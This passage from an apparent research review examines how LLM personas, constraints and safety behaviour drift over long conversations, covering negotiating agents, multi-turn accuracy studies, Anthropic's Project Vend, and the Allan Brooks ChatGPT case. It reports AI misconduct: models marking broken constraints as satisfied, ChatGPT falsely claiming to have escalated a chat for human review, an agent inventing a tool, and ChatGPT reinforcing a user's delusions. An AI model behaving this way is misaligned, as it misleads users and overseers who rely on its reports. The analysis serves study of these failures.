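The simplest version of the explanation doesn't fit Ding and colleagues' long programming sessions, where practical work left several models less assistant-like. Maybe a request makes the model write like whoever would normally answer it. That is usually the default assistant for a recipe or a travel plan, but for hours of terminal commands and error messages it could be something terser and less inclined to explain that it has no preferences.

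No experiment has tracked a model's distance from both the assistant persona and its assigned character in the same conversations. Lu and colleagues' method could measure both in the open-weight models if a second direction were added for Lestat. If the explanation is right, tasks should move the model towards the assistant and away from Lestat at the same time.

### What this predicts for a buyer who bargains hard

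Suppose a company instructs its purchasing agent to open low, concede slowly and ignore appeals to fairness. The default assistant is much more accommodating. If practical exchanges pull the agent towards that default, it is likely to concede more as the negotiation continues, ask for less in return and become more apologetic. The company might not notice, because the agent would still talk sensibly about prices and delivery dates.

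The pull should also affect some roles more than others. A ruthless buyer should drift more than a buyer instructed to be pleasant and reasonable, or a seller who serves customers. The lower rate of echoing among seller agents is consistent with this prediction.

All of this is an inference, since none of the eight characters had anything to buy. It might be wrong because a model has to take the buyer's side to make a counteroffer, whereas it can write a good shortbread recipe without playing Lestat. The seller also keeps addressing the agent as a customer, much as the interviewer kept addressing Lestat by name. In these respects, a negotiation resembles the interviews, in which the models stayed in character longer.

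Cutting dialogues short could be a fairly easy way to test the prediction. An experimenter could stop a negotiation after 0, 3, 6 and 9 rounds and present the buyer with the same offer each time, from a new seller and for a product not yet discussed. A buyer that had drifted would accept more readily or make a weaker counteroffer at the later cuts. Running the same test after equally long small talk would show whether bargaining speeds up the change. The offer must be for a new product because earlier prices for the same product would give the buyer legitimate reasons to respond differently.

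### Sarcastic, cold and companionable characters

If models return to their default, a rude character should become more polite and a distant one should become friendlier. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, found both changes. They tested DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with no added prompt, with a system prompt asking for cynical, sarcastic help, and with one asking for cold, impersonal help that avoided empathy, flattery and any suggestion of being human.

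DeepSeek-V3 wrote 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, about entertainment, finance, medicine or mental health. Every model answered the same scripts in all three conditions, which produced 90,000 replies. A model judge rated the replies for qualities such as empathy and negative emotion. Over the conversations, the sarcastic character grew milder and the cold one grew warmer.

Reani and colleagues also kept only a sliding window of recent messages in the model's input. Once the window was full, the input stopped growing, so increasing length could not explain any further drift. The recent replies could have caused it, because each slightly warmer reply would replace an older, colder one.

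However, both characters started out less warm than the default, so their drift could reflect either a return to the default or a general tendency to become warmer in long conversations. Ko and Geiping's debaters had no assigned personality and also grew friendlier. Testing a gushing, overfamiliar character would separate the two explanations, because it should become cooler if it is returning to the default and warmer if the tendency is general. The fictional characters are better evidence on this point, since they differed from the baseline in various directions and their measured personalities moved towards it on those traits.

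Reani and colleagues are mainly interested in who controls how a chatbot behaves. A developer has good reason to stop a model from playing a harmful character, but a user asking about a tumour or a pension may reasonably prefer an assistant that doesn't offer sympathy. Reani and colleagues treat the system prompt as the most control a user could have, because the settings in ordinary apps are probably weaker. If even a system prompt can't keep an assistant cold for a hundred messages, that user has no reliable way to get the assistant they prefer.

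The users in those scripts mostly wanted some kind of help. AI companions, which play a friend or partner over many conversations, are closer to open-ended use. If practical tasks were the main reason characters fade, companions should stay in character well.

*Best Friends, Not Forever* (Venkit, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) presents ANCHOR, an audit of 2,008 synthetic conversations across 27 companion personas and four models. The audit varies how the interactions are spaced and what kind of memory the model has. One part uses a 102-item questionnaire and a judge's ratings of individual turns to test whether the companion keeps its role, boundaries, values and style. The other part tests whether the companion remembers how the relationship has developed.

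No combination of model and settings reliably preserved either the role or the history. On average, the models answered 44.4% of the questions about the history correctly, and they did little better than guessing among four options on questions about the user's own state. These scores measure memory, so they don't show how often a companion stopped behaving in character. The audit shows that open-ended use is not enough to keep a model in its role, but it didn't include practical tasks for comparison, so it doesn't show whether a task would have changed how long the role lasted.

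ANCHOR's questionnaire and its ratings of individual turns often gave different results on whether a companion had kept its role, and the results also depended on the judging model. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* describes a similar gap in earlier work by some of the same researchers, where models gave stable answers to direct questions about their persona while their spontaneous behaviour changed. So a personality test may overstate how much of a character remains in ordinary conversation. This is a reason for caution about results based only on questionnaires, including half the evidence on Lestat and the others.

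The simulated students with ADHD also drifted out of character without a task. Their symptoms faded even though they were only telling a friend about their school day, a conversation about the character itself. Some of this may be natural, because a student who has already described losing their homework has no need to mention it again. But earlier experiments had found very little drift in students with mild symptoms or none, so the researchers left them out. A return to the default assistant, which is attentive and well organised, would explain that small drift. So would a scale that starts at zero, since a student with few symptoms can't lose many.

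### When to remind a model, and of what

The same study compares several ways to keep the students in character, using 1,200 conversations, 200 in each of six conditions. Two conditions had a reminder after turns 8, 16 and 24. In three others, the software checked the symptom scores every four turns and stepped in only when they had moved too far from the first set of scores. The last condition had no reminders.

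The reminders also differed in content. Some repeated the whole persona description, and others were two sentences telling the model to remember the persona in its system prompt. In the remaining condition, a second model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, received the last four messages and a table of how strongly the student had expressed each of 18 symptoms at first and how strongly it did now. It then wrote two to four sentences about what to change. Every reminder applied only to the student's next reply and was then removed from the history.

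| Reminder | Reduction in the rate of drift |
|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder | 22–27% |
| Full persona description | 35–38% |
| Specific correction | 87% |

If a student's score would have fallen by 10 points without these methods, it would fall by about 7.5 points with the short reminder, 6.5 with the full description and 1.3 with the specific correction.

Carefully choosing when to give a reminder made no clear difference, perhaps because the decline was so steady that a scheduled reminder was nearly always needed when it came. Timing could matter much more in a conversation where drift begins suddenly or only after the task is finished.

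The 87% figure probably overstates the benefit of the specific correction. The second model knew the 18 symptoms and their target levels, and the judges scored the student on those same symptoms, so a student could improve its score by mentioning the right ones without becoming more convincing. The target was also the student's own early behaviour, not the written persona, so a model that began by playing the role badly would be helped to continue doing so. Even so, the large gap between 87% and 38% suggests that telling a model what it is doing wrong often helps more than repeating its role.

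Reminders can also work for reasons unrelated to their message. Ding and colleagues inserted about 78 tokens of text stating that the model was an AI assistant and giving one example of a reply in a required format. This raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points on four tests of strict formatting. A placebo with the same structure but nothing about identity raised it just as much. The ADHD study had no such placebo, so some of the benefit of its weaker reminders could come from the interruption itself.

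Other evidence suggests that repeating the persona does help with fictional characters. *AI YOU Town (2026)* repeated the test with Lestat and the other seven characters, periodically refreshing the persona from a store of memories. This raised the average score for style by 0.91 and for knowledge by 0.85.

In the same project, seven agents with different personalities played 100 turns of Werewolf, a game in which players accuse each other and try to work out who is lying. Werewolf is closer to bargaining than an interview is, because the players have opposed interests and compete to win. Refreshing the persona reduced the change in personality for three of the four models. The change fell from 0.036 to 0.008 for GPT-4o-mini, for example, but rose slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.013 to 0.015. Competition evidently doesn't keep every model's personality fixed, although the changes were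 small even without the refresh.

In-character replies earlier in a conversation do not replace the persona instruction. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking? (2026)* removed the persona from the system prompt but kept the earlier conversation, which can happen by accident when agent software resumes an old session. The persona had been stable, but it became unstable after the removal. Lestat's gradual disappearance shows that the system prompt can also be too weak to maintain a persona, at least over a hundred rounds of tasks for someone else.

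For a buyer's agent, the ADHD results suggest that "remember that you represent the customer" would be a fairly weak reminder. It might work better to tell the agent that it has raised its offer three times and received nothing in return. Software can detect this from the offers, without a model judge or a list of symptoms, so a loss of toughness in bargaining may be easier to correct than a loss of character in conversation. Researchers would still need to check the final price, because an agent could follow the correction in its next message and then go back to conceding.

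## Experiments that separate length from content

Long conversations usually contain more changes of plan and more of the model's own mistakes than short ones, and their later questions are often harder. To separate these differences from length, some experiments give a model the same task in one message or in several, and others add messages that contain nothing new. The results suggest that extra turns do a little harm by themselves, and that late or changing requirements do much more.

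### Human ratings of a training dialogue

Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, used a scene from software that trains people to negotiate. The trainee talks to a virtual character, whose 23 replies came from a human-written script. The researchers had a fine-tuned Llama 3 write an alternative to each one. Thirty-eight people then rated both versions, each covering about half of the scene.

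Ratings of the model's replies fell over the conversation, while ratings of the human-written replies rose slightly. The main result is the difference between the two slopes. For overall quality, rated from 1 to 5, the difference was −0.029 per turn (p = 0.001), so the gap shifted by about 0.64 points in favour of the human-written replies between the first reply and the last. For naturalness and fit with the context, both rated from 1 to 3, the differences were −0.021 and −0.020 per turn.

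The raters also chose the better reply at each point, and their choices showed no significant trend. The model's share of the votes varied widely, from 5% at turn 12 to 68% at turn 19.

These ratings can't show that the number of turns caused the decline. There was only one pair of replies per turn, so a trend may reflect what the scene required at each point. The trainee's lines were also fixed, and the scriptwriters had written them to follow the human replies, not the model's. A model judge found a widening gap in other scenarios too, which makes a quirk of one script a less likely explanation, but those scenarios had the same design.

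### Tasks revealed piece by piece

Laban and colleagues' experiment is better suited to the question because the task stays the same. They ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including Python functions, database queries and summaries. The models scored 39% lower on average when they received the instruction in pieces rather than all at once.

Running each problem ten times made it possible to measure aptitude and unreliability separately. Aptitude, the 90th percentile of the ten scores, fell by 16%, while unreliability, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same problem were typically 50 points apart.

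Rewording doesn't explain the loss. When Laban and colleagues listed all the pieces in one message, models achieved 95.1% of their score on the original instruction. Long inputs don't explain it either, since most of the tasks fitted within 8,000 tokens. Scores fell in the split version even though models could attempt an answer at every turn and only their best attempt counted.

The researchers also split 31 problems into between two and eight pieces. For GPT-4o, the gap between good and bad runs was 19 points with one complete message, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. They conclude that the number of pieces matters little once there are two. The first split widened the gap most per added piece, but for GPT-4o the further 22 points between two pieces and eight is not negligible. GPT-4o-mini fits their conclusion better, with no clear increase after three pieces.

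Models tended to answer too early and then build on their own guesses. In one test, the user ended a failed conversation by restating every requirement in a single message. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when it received the same list with no prior conversation. Missing information can't explain the remaining 14-point gap. Something in the earlier conversation probably interfered, though the cause may have been the final message, which also told the model that its previous answers were wrong.

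Newer models do somewhat better on this test. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated it with models from GPT-5 onwards and found an average accuracy loss of 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10–20%.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of the same tasks and tested eight models, some of them small. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% with one message to 55.4% with several. They scored only the final answer, which is stricter than the scoring in the original test. The table shows two of the stronger models.

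| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, in pieces | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96% | 93% | 97% | 88% |
| Maths | 95% | 77% | 95% | 65% |
| Database queries | 94% | 43% | 94% | 42% |
| Tool calls | 87% | 41% | 95% | 51% |

The database results look odd because five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% on the split version, although they differ a good deal in size. The way the researchers split or scored these tasks may be limiting the scores, in which case the loss is weaker evidence about the models. The near-perfect results for code are probably more informative, because they show that a current model can combine requirements that arrive one at a time.

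Training can also remove most of the loss. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models trained on split maths problems recovered 75–100% of the lost accuracy. If length itself made the loss unavoidable, training should not have helped this much.

All of these conversations had a clear goal, but the answers still became inaccurate. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, found the same in travel booking, a subject close to the hotel negotiations. They gave eight models the same problem either alone or at the end of a booking conversation. In one example, the user wanted the last train that would arrive before sunset, and the instructions gave sunset as 19:57. The reply to the isolated question correctly gave the 17:59. The reply in the booking conversation gave a train leaving at 19:59 and said sunset was at 9:20pm.

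Most of the loss in accuracy came from the multi-turn format, with smaller effects from the assistant's assigned role and its access to tools. The researchers had written the earlier assistant messages themselves, so the models were not following their own mistakes. Such mistakes can make a long conversation worse, but evidently a model can lose accuracy without them.

### Empty turns and changed requirements

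People who delegate a task often change their minds about it. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, simulated users who revealed details late, revised them and switched between related tasks. GPT-5.5's accuracy on maths problems fell from 99% when it received each problem in a single message to 80.5% after six such changes. On software tasks, its accuracy fell less, from 86% to 80%.

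The conversations with more changes were also longer, so a control is needed, which Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide in *When Users Change Their Minds*. Their simulated users added, replaced and withdrew requirements on 125 tasks, and a model succeeded if its final answer met the requirements still in force. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59% of the tasks when it received the final requirements in one message, 34% after a few changes and 18% after many.

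For the control, the user stated the final version of the task in the first message. The rest of the conversation had as many turns as the version with changes, but the user only confirmed that nothing had changed. The average scores, out of 1, were:

| Conversation | Average score |
|---|---|
| One message | 0.778 |
| Same number of turns, no changes | 0.734 |
| Changing requirements | 0.469 |

The extra turns cost 0.044, about a seventh of the total loss.

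The control may understate the harm that extra turns can do. A model that receives the whole task at the start can solve it in its first reply and repeat that answer until the end, so the empty turns only test whether the model spoils a finished answer. The remaining loss of 0.265 has more than one cause, because the users who changed their minds also revealed the task gradually.

Chen, Chen and colleagues inserted extra messages in the middle of an unfinished task. Two messages that asked for clarification and changed nothing lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 8.1 points when the user proposed a change and then rejected it, which left the task unchanged, and by 5.6 points when the change was accepted. So a little over half of the drop from a rejected proposal could come from the interruption, and the rest from the proposal itself.

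In one example, a user wants four bags, which cost $300 in total, suggests buying two and then decides against it. A model that answers $150 has used the rejected quantity. Mentioning a rejected change within a single message still lowered scores by 7.5 points, so this confusion doesn't require a long conversation.

Bargaining routinely produces rejected proposals. After ten rounds, the context may contain nine prices that no longer apply, several of them in the agent's own messages. If the effect carries over, the agent might confirm a price that one side had already withdrawn. Whether it carries over is uncertain, because buyers and sellers expect most offers to fail, and models may have learned to treat an offer differently from a user's change of plan.

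Shortening the transcript does not solve the problem. Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested two systems that summarise or compact the history, which scored 0.354 and 0.392, compared with 0.367 for the full conversation. A summary can keep both an old requirement and its replacement, so the model still has to determine which one applies. A separate program that kept a list of the current requirements raised the score to 0.467. Even a perfectly accurate list raised it only to 0.549 while the old conversation stayed in the context.

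### A hundred turns of bookkeeping

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested much longer conversations. At each of 100 turns, the user reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse or a payment from a budget, and asked a question about the current state. In one version, the model saw the whole transcript. In the other, a program calculated the correct state after each turn, and the model saw only that summary and the new message. Each model had 30 conversations in each version.

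| Model | Transcript, turns 1–5 | Transcript, turns 6–20 | Transcript, turns 21–100 | Summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

Over all 100 turns, accuracy was 52–59 percentage points higher with the summary than with the transcript. In conversations where every question was easy, accuracy after turn 20 was 10–14% with the transcript and 82–86% with the summary, so harder questions do not explain the difference.

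The comparison doesn't isolate length, however, because the summary that shortens the input also removes the model's earlier replies and supplies a correct running total. With the transcript, the model must either add up dozens of events again or rely on its own earlier totals, many of which were wrong. A shorter experiment by Şenol isolates the effect of the replies better. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of 48 split maths problems when it saw only the user's messages, and 69% when it also saw its own replies. Mistral 7B showed a similar effect, but the difference for Llama 4 Scout was not significant.

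The three models in the 100-turn test are also old or small. A newer model, Gemma 4 31B, answered even the hardest questions too well to fit the design, so the speed of the collapse is a poor guide to how a current model would behave.

A company running such a system wouldn't know the correct answers, so Şenol tested three possible signs of failure that don't require them: consistency (how often repeated attempts agree), coherence (a lack of contradiction between reasoning steps), and stability (how similar the wording of repeated attempts is). While GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, its stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98 and its coherence dropped slightly, from 0.54 to 0.47. Its consistency dropped further, from 0.79 to 0.64, but mostly after accuracy had already collapsed. No measure gave a reliable early warning across models, since a model can reason coherently from a wrong total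 on every attempt.

There is also a statistical obstacle. Suppose that a monitor does know which answers are correct, and tracks the share of correct answers over the last $W$ turns of $m$ conversations. Accuracy falls from $p_0$ to $p_1$, and $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$. If the answers are independent, the smallest fall that the monitor can detect is approximately

$$\delta = \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0 + z_{\beta}\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}},$$

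where $\alpha$ is the chance of a false alarm, $\beta$ is the chance of catching a real fall, and each $z$ is the matching point on the normal curve. With $p_0 = 0.8$, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, 20 turns of one conversation reveal only a fall of 24 points or more.

A monitor has even less data in a negotiation. If the negotiation lasts eight turns, the same formula puts the smallest detectable fall at about 38 points, though the approximation is rough for so few answers. Pooling 50 such negotiations reduces this to about 5 points. A company could therefore notice that its agents tend to get worse late in negotiations, but it would have little chance of detecting the decline in any particular one this way.

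### Constraints that models can repeat but don't follow

In the bookkeeping test, a model had to work out what was currently true, but models also break rules fixed from the start that they can still repeat. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models 38 research briefs, each with five to eight firm constraints. The models wrote a proposal and developed it over six turns. In some runs, the user only wrote "Continue." In others, the user kept asking for something more novel or for one more component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to restate the constraints.

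The restatements were 97.3% accurate, but many of the final proposals failed a constraint. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of pressured runs with a correct restatement and a failed constraint ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. These rates count constraints that a proposal only stretched as failures, and such cases made up about nine-tenths of the failures under Opus. More usefully, human raters found an outright violation in 7.7% of the proposals written in one turn and in 36.6% of those written under pressure.

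Pressure did more harm than the number of turns. On a scale from 0 to 4, adherence was about a third of a point lower under pressure than when the user only wrote "Continue." Kruthof scored two models turn by turn, and neither had a sudden drop with "Continue." Under pressure, the share of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's proposals that failed a constraint was 42% at turn 1, 79% at turn 2 and 87% at turn 5. Because 42% already failed at turn 1, much of the final rate isn't drift. Most of the increase came between turns 1 and 2, and Laban and colleagues also saw most of the change in a single step, when they first split an instruction in two. A negotiation of three or four rounds is long enough for such a change.

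The brief was always in the context and the models could reproduce it, so ordinary forgetting can't explain these failures. Their attention to the brief may still have faded, because a request for one more component doesn't direct them back to the constraints the way a question about the constraints does. Pausing to restate the brief helped some models and not others. The failure rate fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen3 235B but only from 93% to 92% for Llama.

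In their final checklists, the models mentioned 229 of the constraints that the judge considered stretched or broken. They marked 223 of these as satisfied and flagged none. If a program can compare the price with the budget, a company shouldn't rely on a purchasing agent's assurance that it stayed within the budget.

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) gives an example in which a user told GPT-5.4 at turn 9 never to recommend a product above $50, and at turn 17 the model recommended $349 headphones. Yet in the ten-round negotiations of TERMS-Bench, recent models very rarely made offers beyond their limits. One possible reason is that every move in these negotiations is a price, so the model has to use its limit each round, whereas eight turns of other shopping questions may give it no reason to.

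A spending limit may also be hard to keep because it is a prohibition. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Mistral Large 3 obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but always carried out required actions. Each required action leaves an example in the transcript for later replies to follow, while obeying a prohibition leaves nothing to copy. Padding with the same number of tokens did not reproduce the decline, so the content of the added text mattered more than its length. The difference between prohibitions and required actions may not hold for other models.

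Keeping track of rules that change is harder still. In *StateWise* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B followed 89% of the current constraints at the first turn and 65% at the eighth. When the researchers told the model to write out the current constraints before each answer, it did worse, and its lists were completely right only 0.3% of the time. Kruthof's models were larger, but their task was also easier because the brief never changed. A buyer's agent has to keep track of both a private limit that stays fixed and terms that change with every offer.

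### What these tests can measure in free chat

Most of these experiments have no counterpart in free chat. Researchers cannot put a whole open-ended conversation about consciousness into one message and check whether the model reaches the same answer. Such a conversation also has no verified state to summarise and no withdrawn requirement that could end up in the final result. Laban and colleagues used only tasks with an analytical solution, and they leave open whether the same loss occurs in tasks such as creative writing.

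The closest comparison is *TurnWise* (2026), which measures a model's replies in multi-turn chat against its own single-turn performance. Even GPT-5 Chat did worse in the multi-turn setting. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' follow-up questions, and GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 afterwards. But that study had no control of equal length, and a patient's second question may be harder than the first.

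Some of these methods would also work in open-ended chat. An experimenter could add empty turns, or give the model a standing rule and ask it to restate the rule after each violation. Human raters could also be used, since they can judge any kind of reply.

A goal also creates ways to fail that open-ended chat doesn't have. When a buyer changes an order from four bags to two, the seller has to update the total, while the same change in a chat between friends is unlikely to make the next reply wrong. None of the controlled tests used a live negotiation, though one would not be difficult to run. Two agents could reach the same final terms after either six rejected offers or six messages about delivery that change nothing, and then write out the contract. If the contract had the wrong price more often after the rejected offers, the cause would be the old offers rather than the number of turns.

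## Records from systems in use

Most of the experiments so far used short conversations written or simulated for the purpose. Systems in ordinary use run for days or months and can lose people money or cause them distress, but there is no matching shop or friendship that differs in only one feature to compare them with. Records of such systems can show that a kind of drift happens, but they are much weaker evidence of how often or why it happens.

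### A shop with sales targets

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which a Claude agent named Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius found suppliers, set prices and haggled over Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It had an explicit standing goal. The system prompt from the first phase, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, told the agent to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

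For phase two, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs revised the instructions, moved to newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5) and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius reported to Cash in a Slack channel where the two discussed strategy. The baseline for measuring drift is therefore each agent's assigned role, shopkeeper for Claudius and demanding manager for Cash.

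Claudius lost money in phase one, but weeks at a loss largely disappeared as phase two went on. Anthropic counts procedures among the most effective changes. One required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product, which led to higher prices, longer waits and more realistic promises. But the models, tools and prompts also changed, and the employees grew tired of pressing for discounts, so the record can't show how much the procedures contributed.

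Cash, the manager, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Axel Backlund, a founder of Andon Labs, said in *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, that Cash was strict at first but would allow an exception when Claudius pleaded a customer's difficult circumstances, and that the two eventually held much the same view. Cash drifted from its assigned role during work conversations about prices, as one would expect if a tough negotiator slides back towards being a helpful assistant.

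At night the agents drifted in a different way. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Claudius and Cash had been chatting for hours about "eternal transcendence", much as copies of Claude do when they have no task. In one message, Cash celebrated going from $0 to $527 in under 13 hours as the pair's "ultimate final achievement". So the agents were still talking about their sales goal, but they were celebrating the figures and had no decision to make about them.

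A standing goal such as "make a profit" probably fails to structure idle talk because it doesn't determine the next message. When a customer requests a product, the reply needs a price, and the procedure specifies how to find one. When the only new message is a colleague's praise, the goal doesn't point to any particular reply. The channel also had no end condition, so each congratulatory message received another. In a negotiation, by contrast, every offer needs an answer and a deal ends the conversation.

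Lukas Petersson, the other founder, has a similar explanation. He thinks that over hours of talk, the agents' context fills up with their own words instead of outside information, and they converge on the behaviour they learned in training. This possible cause can't be separated from the others in this case, because Claudius and Cash were also copies of the same model and their chats were very long.

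Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) comes closer to a comparison. The company had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies, and three agents in a hierarchy ran one of them. These agents were consistently wordier and less professional with each other than with customers. Their business goal was the same in both settings, so the goal alone can't explain the difference. The agents may have behaved differently with customers because customers were human, asked for specific things, or left once they had them.

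An agent can also drift when it has urgent work but no useful step to take, not only when it is idle. Once, customers wanted refunds that only Andon Labs staff could issue, and the staff didn't respond for a while. The chief executive agent began reasoning in capital letters about a nuclear payment apocalypse and created many practically meaningless notes and tasks. In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated version of the shop, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business but found that the simulation had no way to stop. It then reported the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as cybercrime, in increasingly frantic messages. The simulation kept only a sliding window of recent text, so a growing context couldn't explain any escalation after the window filled. An agent may therefore need a possible next action, or permission to stop, more than it needs a goal.

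During these months, Andon Labs saw no operations agent overrule or bypass the chief executive, so an audit that checked only who obeyed whom would have found nothing wrong.

Reminding an agent of its goal at the right moment seemed to help. One agent declared a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck, and took orders that would have cost about $493,000 to fill. After somebody asked whether this was financially viable, it asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled the orders. Andon Labs reports that reminders of the profit goal often counteract customers' demands. Unlike a line in the system prompt, the reminder came as a message that needed an answer. But these are observations by the people running the shop, who had no matched set of agents without reminders.

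Anthropic eventually stopped the overnight rambling with what it calls more aggressive prompting. Backlund said in 2026 that the latest models also divide the work between them quite well. Current agents may therefore behave differently, but working in a real business, with real money and a manager, did not prevent the rambling in the earlier ones.

Andon Labs has since tested a commercial goal with no end point. It gave four models a radio station each, with the same starting prompt and $20, according to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*. Andon Labs told the models to build a personality, make money and assume that the broadcast never ends, according to Android Authority's summary. Radio Online's *AI-Run Radio Experiment Reveals Distinct Personalities* describes results that ranged from calm and polished to repetitive, conspiracy-focused and politically activist.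 Developing a strange personality is arguably consistent with the instructions, so only some of this counts as drift. Each model also ran only one station, so its tendencies can't be distinguished from chance.

### A million words with one user

The best-documented personal case is Allan Brooks's, a Canadian who spent 21 days in May 2025 in an escalating exchange with ChatGPT. Zeff (2025) reports in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* that Brooks came to believe he had discovered a new mathematics powerful enough to take down the internet. He had no history of mental illness and gave up the belief with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini, according to Fortune (2025).

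Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission. They run to more than a million words. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes ChatGPT telling Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and urging him to report security flaws to the US National Security Agency. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in these transcripts, so software could have detected at least part of the problem. The messages are plainly far from the target here, which is the behaviour OpenAI intends for its default assistant.

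Brooks had what looked like a research project, and ChatGPT kept suggesting next steps for it. But the conversation lacked a result that would have forced either of them to stop if the theory was wrong. A coding assistant gets such a result when a program fails its tests, and a buyer gets one when a seller refuses a price.

When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI, it replied that it had escalated the matter internally and triggered a flag for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could do neither. One of Andon Labs' vending agents, running on GPT-5, similarly insisted to a member of staff that it had a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, and invented a name for it. Models make such claims in short business exchanges too, so a false claim late in a long chat may have little to do with the chat's length.

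Gemini's help suggests that a model without the shared history could detect the problem, but Gemini is also a different model from ChatGPT. A cleaner test would cut the transcripts at several points, give each piece to the version of ChatGPT that Brooks used, and ask the same question about his theory each time. A million words would not fit in a context window of a million tokens, so an experimenter would also need to know which parts of the record ChatGPT had in its input on each day.

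### What OpenAI has said and changed

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of a model that correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that violates its safeguards.

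OpenAI's statement is strong evidence, since the company can see far more conversations than any outside researcher and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. But it doesn't give a failure rate or the length at which failures become likely. It also doesn't separate the effect of the number of messages from the effect of what distressed people tend to write in them.

As one remedy, ChatGPT was by then suggesting breaks during very long sessions. According to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, safety researchers had proposed this months earlier, after a study with an MIT lab, but some colleagues thought the study too small, and the idea stalled until reports of severe effects on users emerged. OpenAI then announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. Nick Turley,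 the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch applies to single messages and is temporary. The replacement model presumably still receives the earlier replies, which could influence it as they would the original model.

The first published measurement appeared in October 2025, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. OpenAI built a test from long, difficult conversations chosen because models were likely to fail them, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. OpenAI doesn't specify whether this means 95% of conversations or 95% of replies. The difference matters because if each reply had an independent 95% chance of being safe, only about 36% of conversations with 20 replies would be safe throughout.

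OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports further gains from new training. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. This must be a different test from the one with the 95% score, since 95% can't rise by half. It also concerns a different failure, in which the model doesn't notice that something said earlier makes a later, innocent-looking request dangerous. Fixing that requires more attention to the history. In the failure OpenAI described in August, the history seems to have weakened the model's caution, so progress on one failure doesn't guarantee progress on the other.

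The same update introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry serious warnings from one conversation to the next for a limited time. They resemble the running record of requirements that helped models when tasks changed. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes that would carry over into later conversations.

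In a small controlled pilot, *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested whether regular interruptions help. They simulated nine users in 12-turn conversations. Each user had one conversation with periodic grounding (prompts at intervals to steer the model back to what the evidence supports), one with a single safety instruction, and one with neither. The researchers removed the prompts from the transcripts, and two model judges then scored how far the assistant had confirmed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

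Periodic grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73; p = 0.0078). The p-value equals 4/512, close to the minimum of 2/512 for a two-sided exact test on nine pairs, because the signs of nine differences can be flipped in 512 ways. Nearly all the simulated users must therefore have shown a difference in the same direction.

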